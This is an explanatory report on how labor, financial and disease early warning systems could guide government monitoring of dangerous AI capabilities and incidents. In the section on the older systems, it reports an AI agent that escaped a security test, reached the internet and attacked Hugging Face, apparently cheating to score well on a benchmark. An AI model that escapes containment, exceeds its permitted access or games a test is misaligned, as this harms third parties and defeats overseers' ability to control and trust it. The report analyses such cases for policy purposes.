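# Labor, financial and disease early warning systems as models for monitoring dangerous AI capabilities

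## What would a national early warning system for AI watch?

An early warning system regularly takes measurements, compares them with what is normal, and alerts someone who can act, before a harm arrives or while it is still small. Governments have run such systems for decades. Statistical agencies track hiring and layoffs for signs of a recession, central banks track credit for signs of a banking crisis, and health agencies track clinic visits and laboratory results for signs of an epidemic. For artificial intelligence (AI), only parts of such a system exist so far. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists public institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities before release, laws that require companies to report serious incidents, and national registers that rank risks by likelihood and impact. Whether these parts could form a warning system depends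 first on what the system would have to watch.

### Capabilities and incidents

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm. The usual examples are skilled help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Monitoring capabilities means finding out which systems have them, who controls those systems and what it costs to use them. The standard tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score different models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary US framework from June 2026 in which the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models, the most capable of their time.

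An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Monitoring incidents means collecting reports of harm and near misses and looking for patterns in them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, does this using news articles. Its monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

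Dangerous capabilities and incidents can each occur without the other. A model may have a dangerous capability for months while nobody uses it, and a system can cause harm because it is not capable enough, as when a face-matching tool sends police to the wrong door. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the main reason not to rely on incident reports alone. Without a view into development, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model exists before its release, or even afterward. But the paper also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Incident reports are therefore also useful as evidence of abilities and failures that testers did not think to look for.

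There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an incident as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident, and it counts near misses (events that could have become incidents but did not) as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents instead, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. An AI agent's failed attempt to break into a hospital's server would therefore add to the incident count under the 2025 definition but not under the OECD's.

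On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their reports, websites and policy documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording (Wiley Rein, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). For now the new term has the old meaning, because the order borrows the statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition covers even a film recommender, whereas in the industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Giella also found both terms on some agencies'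 pages, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". A US document about "SI incidents" published since September 2026 is therefore about AI in the ordinary sense.

### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments should watch AI continuously because it kept catching them off guard. Facial recognition, convincingly faked video and the recommendation algorithms of large platforms had all reached the public before officials had a clear view of them, although researchers had been developing the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but they learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too ad hoc and too slow. Much of the information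 needed for monitoring was already public, since AI researchers routinely publish papers, benchmark results and details of the computing power they use.

The proposal rests on a distinction between measurement and monitoring. A measurement reduces uncertainty about a question at one moment. In 2018, for instance, the Gender Shades project audited commercial computer vision systems and found that they performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Monitoring repeats the measurement to show changes over time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn occasional audits like these into continuous monitoring of both the systems in use and the new capabilities emerging from research. They also hoped to compare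 trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than AI for defending them, for example, a government could put money into defence.

Early warning was only one of six uses they had in mind, and they gave it little space. The others included checking products against regulation, steering research funding and comparing one country's AI sector with another's. They described something closer to a statistical service than an alarm. They foresaw that it could fail if a government set up a measuring body that had little connection to the officials who make decisions, so they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need. The suggested pilots included a national record of concrete harms from AI and a running account of who controls the talent, data and computing power that AI development needs.

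They also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address. The information gap between companies and the state would widen until an unpleasant surprise led to hurried, badly informed laws. Private funders would step in with measurement schemes that suited commercial interests. Five years later, the prediction about the information gap looks the most accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists real-time warning indicators for rapid capability gains among the field's unfilled gaps.

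### Signals before, during and after the harm

An early warning indicator is a quantity that someone measures regularly because it should change before a harmful event happens. Many useful measures change too late to qualify. The Conference Board's *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project*, which publishes the best-known US indexes of this kind, sorts economic measures by their timing. Leading indicators turn before the economy does, coincident indicators turn at about the same time, and lagging indicators turn afterwards. LibreTexts' *Leading Coincident and Lagging Economic Indicators* explains that building permits are a leading indicator because they come before construction, which tends to change before most other activity. The number of people on payrolls is coincident. The average length of unemployment is lagging, because it can keep rising well after a recovery has begun.

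Whether a signal is leading, coincident or lagging depends on the event it is measured against, which here is the first serious harm from a dangerous AI capability. The earliest signals are the inputs to development, above all computing power. Whittlestone and Clark argued that inputs may sometimes give earlier warning than test results, and that for language models in particular, the computing power used in development bears directly on how much good or harm the model can do. The next signals come from inside the companies, such as how many experiments they run and how much of their code AI agents write, followed by test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", set so that the alert comes if a model might reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests.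 Near misses can also give warning before the harm, if anyone records them. Abuse that a company detects on its own servers as it happens is a coincident signal, while press reports, lawsuits and most entries in incident databases are lagging ones.

A warning system has to specify the event it is meant to predict before it can class an indicator as leading or lagging. A test result, for example, lags the capability, because a model must exist before anyone can test it, but it leads the harm if the test takes place before the model is widely available. Earlier indicators also seem to be less precise. A rise in computing power is little help in predicting which ability a model will have or whether anyone will misuse it, whereas a newspaper report of an AI-assisted attack is quite specific but comes too late to prevent the harm.

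### Alarms and counts

An indicator becomes an alarm only once somebody has chosen a threshold, the value at which the alarm sounds or a duty begins. Burnt toast will set off a household smoke detector with a low threshold, causing a false alarm, which is an alarm with no harmful event after it. If the threshold is high, a smouldering sofa may fill the room with smoke before the detector sounds. This is a missed event, harm with no alarm before it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

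How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, or how often the harmful event happens. Kitchen fires are rare, so most alarms from even a good smoke detector will be false, set off by things like burnt toast. The most severe harms people fear from AI would presumably be rare too, so a warning system for them would have the same problem. Even after decades of work on the US leading index, the Conference Board still calls "false signals" inevitable.

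A rising count of AI incidents does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The OECD's *AI Incidents* reports an exponential increase in AI incidents in the available data, but warns that those in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of the total. AI systems may have become more dangerous, or many more people may be using equally dangerous systems. The data lack a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. A city can have more car crashes than a village simply because more people drive there. Reporters may also have become more interested in AI. That would raise reporting propensity, the chance that an event is noticed and recorded once it has happened, so the count could rise even if the number of events stayed the same. The increase could have any of these causes or a combination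 of them.

### Invention and diffusion

Two models with the same benchmark score can pose quite different problems for a government, depending on how they are released. Suppose a new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. If three companies have such a model and offer it only through their own servers, they can monitor how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts, and the government can ask those three companies for more information. If an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The developer can't see how people use it, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

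Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few developers who first have it to many users, at low cost and with fewer safeguards. Facial recognition is an early case. Whittlestone and Clark traced its policy problems to rapid deployment and "broad diffusion", mainly by private firms. A monitoring system that tracks only the best score in the world will detect new abilities but not their spread, which shows up in measures such as the price of using a model, the hardware needed to run it and the abilities of the latest freely downloadable models.

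The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Researchers have begun to measure this lag, which limits what a warning can achieve. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) proposed that the US Congress make the Bureau of Industry and Security a clearinghouse for reports on dual-use capabilities, those with both legitimate and harmful uses. The purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible before word of a capability gets out. Defenders could repair a good deal of software during a two-year lag, but if the lag were only a few weeks, the report would reach them at nearly the same time as the attackers' tools.

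### What to ask of the older systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, had escaped from a security test and reached the internet. The agent then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who rejects the word "rogue" and says the agent cheated to do well on a benchmark. This was one of several cases that year in which agents left their test environments, and together they made early warning urgent. The case also blurs the line between capabilities and incidents, because a test of a dangerous capability became an incident.

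Labor statistics, financial supervision and disease surveillance have all had to deal with late data, reluctant informants and false alarms. Asking the same three questions about each can help show what AI monitoring could adopt from them.

Labor, financial and disease early warning systems track quantities such as jobs, loans and cases of illness, and researchers have long studied how these relate to harm. AI has many benchmarks, but researchers understand much less about what a given score implies for risk.

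A national early warning system would probably need internal data from AI companies. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, many of the most informative signs that AI is speeding up its own development are proprietary, such as the pace of experiments and the share of code that AI agents write. Whittlestone and Clark explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. They expected governments to manage with what an ordinary customer could find out, which now looks too modest.

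*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal that borrows from bank regulation, stresses that discovering a risk is different from acting on it. As of July 2026, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor the US government's AI testing centre had a mandate to collect compulsory reports of AI incidents or to respond to them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* adds that AI may be too unpredictable for plans built around one expected scenario, because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and capabilities can appear abruptly. One answer is to agree in advance that if a model crosses a stated threshold, named people will take specified actions. This removes the need to forecast when the model will cross the threshold, but someone must still be measuring its capabilities when it does, and someone must have the authority to carry out the response.

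## How do labor statistics warn of a downturn, and what could AI monitoring copy?

The United States has several sets of labor figures that can signal a recession, rather than a single alarm. Some move early, while others give a fuller picture later. The Department of Labor's Bureau of Labor Statistics produces most of them.

### Five sources of labor data

The earliest figures come from companies that are about to cut jobs. Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice of a layoff affecting 50 or more workers at one site, as SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) explains. These notices do not cover small firms or gradual cuts.

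People who lose their jobs can claim unemployment insurance, and the Department of Labor counts new claims every week. Claims tend to rise before a recession starts, so the Conference Board includes them in its leading index. Job openings, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks in a monthly survey of employers, also tend to fall early, because a company can withdraw a job advertisement more easily than it can dismiss someone.

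The best-known figures come from two other monthly surveys. In the household survey, interviewers ask people what they were doing in the week containing the 12th of the month. Someone counts as unemployed if they had no job, were available for work and had looked for it in the past four weeks. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the number who are working or unemployed. In the payroll survey, employers report how many people they paid in the pay period containing the 12th. *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by Manning and Mance of the Bureau, reports that this survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites.

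| Figures | Timing | First published | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance layoff notices | Leading | About two months before the layoffs | Employers may postpone or cancel |
| New unemployment claims | Leading | Five days after the week ends | Small correction a week later |
| Job openings | Leading | About five weeks after the month ends | A month later, then yearly |
| Payroll employment | Coincident | Usually the first Friday of the next month | In each of the next two months, then yearly |
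| Unemployment rate | Coincident as a recession starts, lagging as it ends | Same day as payroll employment | Yearly, for seasonal adjustment |

The first payroll estimate uses only the replies that arrived in time. The Bureau revises it twice as late replies come in, and once a year it corrects the whole series using unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every employer. The yearly correction can be large. In September 2025, the Bureau preliminarily estimated that it had overstated employment in March of that year by 911,000 jobs, or about 0.6 percent.

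### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm devised a recession alarm that uses only the unemployment rate. *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* defines the alarm as sounding when the average rate over the last three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months. Averaging over three months keeps one odd survey result from setting it off. The Bureau barely revises the unemployment rate, so the alarm seldom changes after the fact.

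The most recent alarm came with the data for July 2024. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in May, 4.1 in June and 4.3 in July, an average of 4.13. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60. The difference, 0.53 points, was just over the threshold. If July's rate had been 4.1, the difference would have been 0.47 and the alarm would not have gone off.

Until then the rule had an excellent record. Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* reports that it had triggered by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. Twice, in December 1959 and October 1969, it triggered before the recession began, and it gave one false alarm, in November 1976. The rule therefore mostly confirms recessions quickly rather than forecasting them, but it is still much faster than the official announcement. The committee of economists that dates US recessions did not announce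 until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

This is fast enough for the rule's original purpose of triggering government payments automatically once a recession had started. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill with a similar design in October 2026. It would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

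No recession followed the Sahm rule's alarm in July 2024. Sahm had doubted the alarm from the start, and *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) quoted her the day it sounded as saying that "this time really could be different". By October 2026 the indicator was back at 0.00. The usual explanation is that the unemployment rate can rise because companies are cutting jobs or because more people are looking for them, and the rule treats both kinds of increase alike. The blog atpercent points to roughly three million additional foreign-born workers, who raised the number of job seekers while employers were still hiring.

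A threshold for AI could fail in a similar way. A model might score higher on a cyberattack benchmark because it has become better at attacking computers, or because the test questions leaked into its training data. Sahm could check her half-point threshold against decades of recessions, but nobody has a comparable series of AI disasters to use in setting an AI threshold.

### The yield curve

The yield curve compares interest rates on short-term and long-term government bonds. Long-term rates are usually higher. When they fall below short-term rates, the curve is inverted, often because investors expect a weak economy and lower interest rates. Inversions have preceded every US recession since the late 1960s, usually by six months to two years, which makes the yield curve a leading indicator.

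In July 2022 the ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate and stayed there until September 2024, the longest inversion on record, but no recession had followed by the autumn of 2026. When the Sahm rule was triggered in 2024, Real Investment Advice's *The Sahm Rule, Employment, And Recession Indicators* added it to a "long list" of indicators that already pointed to a recession. Their agreement turned out to be weak evidence. The unusual post-pandemic economy probably affected several of these indicators at once, so they were less independent than they looked. AI benchmarks that all rise together might be no more independent, especially if they test similar skills.

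### Definitions, dates and revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used nearly the same definition of unemployment for decades, so its figures are comparable from year to year, even if people can dispute what the rate leaves out, such as people who want a job but have given up looking. Under rules from the White House budget office, it also announces publication dates well in advance, so an official can't quietly hold back a bad number until after an election. But the Bureau released inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024, and in June 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general found that it needed more safeguards (Revell (2026), *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*). When the Bureau revises a figure, it publishes the change, and anyone can still look up the original. Employers can answer its surveys frankly because the law bars the Bureau from passing their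 individual answers to regulators.

A government institute that tests AI models could copy labor statistics agencies by running the same tests on every frontier model, publishing the results on dates fixed in advance and keeping its old estimates available when it corrects them. The US framework of June 2026 is much less open. Under it, the National Security Agency selects frontier models with a secret benchmark, so outsiders cannot check whether the agency held two companies' models to the same standard. Some secrecy is justified because developers could train their models on published questions, but the agency could publish its method and schedule without revealing the questions.

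Fixed definitions would be harder to copy because AI benchmarks, unlike the unemployment rate, regularly become useless once models reach the top score. Testers then need a harder benchmark, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. The best remedy is probably to run both tests on the same models for a while, which would give analysts some way to link the two series.

### Falling response and political pressure

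The Bureau's surveys depend on people being willing to answer them. The Bureau reports that the response rate for its payroll survey fell from about 60 percent before the pandemic to about 43 percent in 2025. Manning and Mance acknowledge this decline and that some users of the data have criticized the revisions. A low response rate makes a survey inaccurate if the companies that stop replying differ from those that continue, and struggling firms may well be more likely to stop.

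The Bureau also has fewer people to deal with such problems. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that the cuts have hit both it and the Census Bureau hard, and that experts expect replacing the lost expertise to take time.

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. The opinion column *On unemployment* (Lou, 2026) compares that report with the one of October 2, 2026, which showed fewer new jobs (29,000), downward revisions of 60,000 and the same unemployment rate of 4.2 percent.

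Statistical agencies should correct their early estimates in public, but Trump treated this as a sign of manipulation when he dismissed the commissioner. Future commissioners now have a reason to fear large revisions, and people may begin to doubt the figures even if no commissioner ever alters one. An AI testing institute would be at least as vulnerable if a minister could dismiss its head over an unwelcome result, because it would lack the Bureau's long record and have few independent figures to compare with its own.

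### Counting the businesses that use AI

The US government already uses a survey to measure the spread of AI. Every two weeks the Census Bureau surveys businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included a question on AI since September 2023. The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". The share answering yes jumped from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from the new wording, which allowed a company that used AI only to write advertisements, for example, to answer yes.

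Before the change, some researchers took the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. They were puzzled that 35 to 40 percent of workers reported using it when only 5 to 7 percent of firms did. Most of the puzzle came from the question's wording. Even the new figure may be too low. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask about each, which seems to help people remember. From the European results, the St. Louis Fed predicted that about 34 percent of US firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice the share measured with the new American question later that year.

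The measured rate of AI use also depends on whether small firms count as much as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

These surveys do contain one leading indicator, a Census Bureau question about whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months. About 9 percent did at the start of 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) noted that actual use matched that figure by the end of June. The next forecast was a little too high. More than 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, but the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts actual use at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

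If a regulator started to include near misses in its count of AI incidents, the count would show a jump similar to the one in November 2025, and newspaper readers might mistake it for a wave of accidents. The Census Bureau may soon change its questions again. In September 2026 it asked for comments on a plan to revise the survey's coverage of AI, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

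### Payroll records

Payroll records don't depend on how a question about AI is worded, because companies keep them to pay people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used anonymous records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate the work, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

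They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most open to automation and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, which left the first set about 19 percent below the second relative to where each started. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Companies had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them rather than help with them.

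It is unclear whether AI caused this. The jobs that language models can do are mostly office jobs, and many other things have affected office jobs since 2022.

- **Education.** When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least affected groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. They argue that this may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college.
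- **Earlier trends.** Frank and colleagues found that these jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs had boomed in the pandemic and were back at their earlier relative level by late 2022, yet kept declining for more than three years afterwards.
- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link to AI.
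- **Unusual firms.** ADP's clients are not typical of the economy. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, against 13 points in the ADP data. Within professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree.

Hiring for entry-level office jobs appears to have fallen, but the size of the fall across the whole economy and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

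The researchers also handled a change of method well. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, using a more complicated calculation. When they switched to a simpler one, they recalculated the old data and got 15 percent for July 2025. The increase from 15 to 19 percent therefore reflects a change in the labor market, not in the method.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates these figures, suggests that some groups of workers could be a leading indicator for the broader economy. This is plausible but can't be tested yet, because the broad decline that young workers' jobs are supposed to predict has not happened.

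### Asking employers whether AI took the jobs

In March 2025 New York's labor department added a checkbox to its layoff notices, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed. About a year later it had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. None of them named AI as the reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

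Employers cite AI more often elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts across the country, found that companies had cited AI for 142,393 of them in 2026 by the end of November, or 21 percent of the total (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The two counts cover different places and periods, but this hardly explains the difference between zero and 21 percent. Companies may like to mention AI to investors, who could see it as a sign of efficiency, but prefer not to mention it on a government form. Neither number is a reliable count of the jobs that AI has replaced.

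Even honest answers on layoff notices would miss most of AI's effect on jobs if AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer people, as the payroll records suggest. In a New York Fed survey of businesses in its region, very few had laid anyone off because of AI, though some had cut back on hiring.

Lawmakers have continued to work on reporting rules all the same:

- **California** passed SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, employers must disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish quarterly totals.
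- **Connecticut** has required employers to report on layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI since October 2026.
- **New York's** legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which was waiting for the governor's signature in late August 2026. It would require yearly reports from listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. They would have to include jobs that they left unfilled because of AI, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).
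- **In Congress**, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions on AI to federal surveys and also require disclosure in mass layoffs. Both were still only bills in early December 2026.

New York's new act seems the most useful of these because it covers hiring as well as firing. It still relies on employers to decide what AI caused, and GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can do this reliably. A manager may decide not to replace a departing clerk because of AI, a bad quarter and high interest rates together.

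### Why adoption figures reveal little about danger

A government can learn from all these sources roughly how many businesses use AI, which kinds of business use it most, and whether young people are finding it harder to get certain jobs, but it can learn very little about dangerous capabilities. The Census Bureau asks whether a business uses AI, so a firm that has a chatbot write its invoices would give the same answer as a firm with an agent that can break into computer networks.

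Labor statistics are also designed to detect changes that affect many people. One percentage point in the business survey represents tens of thousands of firms. A serious attack using AI might need only a few people with the right model, and they would not respond to a survey about it.

The figures also lag too far behind what AI can do, although employment among young programmers may be a leading indicator of broader job losses. Companies have to hear about a new model, try it and trust it before they change their hiring, and the statistics appear later still. By the time payroll records showed that AI could do a junior programmer's work, anyone who wanted to misuse the same skill would have had access to it for months or years.

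Adoption figures could be more useful as a measure of exposure, which incident counts lack. But the government would need to ask businesses how much they use AI, not only whether they do. A company that goes from ten AI conversations a week to ten thousand still counts as a single yes in the Census Bureau's survey.

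## How do central banks look for a coming financial crisis, and does the method suit AI?

Central banks and financial supervisors look for conditions that tend to build up a year or more before a banking crisis. Banks can fail within days, so an alarm like the Sahm rule, which mostly confirms a recession after it has begun, would be of little use. Central banks and supervisors took much of their method from research on currency crises, in which investors rush to sell a country's money and its exchange rate collapses, as Thailand's did in 1997.

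### Sorting past alarms

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed the signals approach in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They collected 15 monthly indicators for 20 countries between 1970 and 1995, when those countries had 76 currency crises. Each indicator has a threshold, and any month it crosses that threshold counts as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

Researchers set the thresholds relative to each country's own history, because a ten percent fall in exports might be routine for an oil producer but extraordinary for Switzerland. *Leading indicators of balance of payments crises*, a Bank of England paper, explains that they choose the threshold separately for each indicator to balance the risk of missing a crisis against the risk of a false signal.

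To judge an indicator, economists sort past periods into a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose someone tests an indicator on 200 periods, 20 of which came shortly before a crisis:

| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| No alarm | 5 | 144 | 149 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm periods with an alarm divided by the share of crises preceded by one. Here the indicator went off in 36 of 180 calm periods (0.20) and before 15 of 20 crises (0.75), so the ratio is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 is worthless because its alarms are just as common in calm periods as before crises.

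A ratio of 0.27 is quite good, yet only 15 of the 51 alarms (29 percent) were right, because there were nine calm periods for every crisis. The indicator is still informative, since an alarm raised the chance of a crisis from 10 percent to 29 percent. In general, an alarm divides the odds against a crisis by 1 over the ratio. Here that is about 3.7, which lowers the odds from 9 to 1 to 2.4 to 1. If only one period in a thousand came before a crisis, an equally good indicator would be right about once in 270 alarms.

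The ratio can also make an indicator that rarely gives a warning look better than it is. One that flagged 2 of the 20 crises and 2 of the 180 calm periods would have a ratio of 0.11, much better than 0.27, but would miss 18 crises. A government's choice between the two indicators should depend on how much harm missed crises and false alarms do.

### How well the signals worked

The best indicators in the original study included exports, the value of the currency relative to its trend, and share prices. The Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998 then tested the approach on events outside the original data. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that it anticipated some of the crises of those two years fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, a later review, lists a high rate of false alarms and an inability to predict exactly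 when a crisis would come. The review also describes how Berg and Pattillo compared the signals approach with a probit model, which combines the indicators into a single estimated probability of a crisis. The probit model was only slightly better, and both methods beat guessing.

The signals approach can identify countries that are more likely than usual to have a crisis, but a finance minister who receives an alarm doesn't know whether to expect one next month, in two years or not at all.

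### The credit-to-GDP gap

International regulators chose the credit-to-GDP gap as their main indicator for banking crises. The credit-to-GDP ratio compares what a country's households and non-financial companies owe with what the economy produces in a year. The ratio tends to rise over the decades as financial systems grow, so a high ratio need not be a bad sign. The gap therefore measures the difference between the ratio and its long-term trend. *Credit where credit is due*, from SEACEN, a research and training centre for Asian central banks, describes the trend as the level the ratio should have in "normal" times.

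Someone has to estimate that normal level. The usual tool, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, draws a smooth line through the data. If c is the actual ratio in each quarter t and μ is the trend, the filter chooses the trend that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The number λ sets the weight of the second part. If λ is small, the trend follows every bump in the data, leaving almost no gap. If λ is very large, the trend is nearly a straight line. Economists typically use 1,600 for quarterly output, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, uses 400,000 for credit. This assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, or roughly 30 years.

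In 2010 the committee published a guide that turns the gap into a countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times so that they can absorb losses in bad ones. Up to a gap of 2 percentage points, the guide suggests no buffer. Between 2 and 10 points the buffer rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more), and it stays there if the gap grows further:

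buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose credit is 156 percent of GDP and its trend is 150 percent. The gap is 6 percentage points, so the suggested buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital, and would normally have a year to raise it. National authorities don't have to follow the guide and can use their own judgment.

### A trend that changes afterwards

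Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, tested how reliable the gap would have been for American officials at the time. They used 63 successive editions of the US data to calculate the gap officials would have seen, and compared it with the gap calculated from all the data up to the end of 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With most ways of estimating the trend, the early and final gaps had opposite signs 25 to 40 percent of the time. Basel's very smooth trend did somewhat better than most because it moves less when new data arrive.

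Corrections to the credit and GDP figures explain little of this. The problem is mainly that the filter estimates the trend less reliably at the end of the data. It can use data from before and after 1995 to estimate the trend for 1995, but it has no later data for the latest quarter. A temporary boom and a lasting change in how much people borrow can look the same until several more years of data have come in.

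The errors would have affected policy. Edge and Meisenzahl assumed that officials would raise the buffer whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. Whichever method they used, the final figures confirmed at most 40 percent of these alarms. Several methods would have led officials to raise the buffer between 2001 and 2003, although the final gap was not especially large. A two-percentage-point buffer in mid-2003 could have left banks as much as $67 billion short of the capital they needed to meet the requirement and keep a small safety margin. Earlier research suggests that banks lend $1.50 to $1.86 less for each dollar of capital they lack, so the buffer could have reduced lending while the economy was still recovering from a recession.

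*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* responds to the gap's critics. It accepts that many of their objections have merit but argues that some misinterpret the buffer's purpose and the indicator's role. It finds that the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. If the aim is to have banks ready for a crisis, the gap calculated at the time has to be high before crises happen, but it doesn't have to match a figure calculated ten years later.

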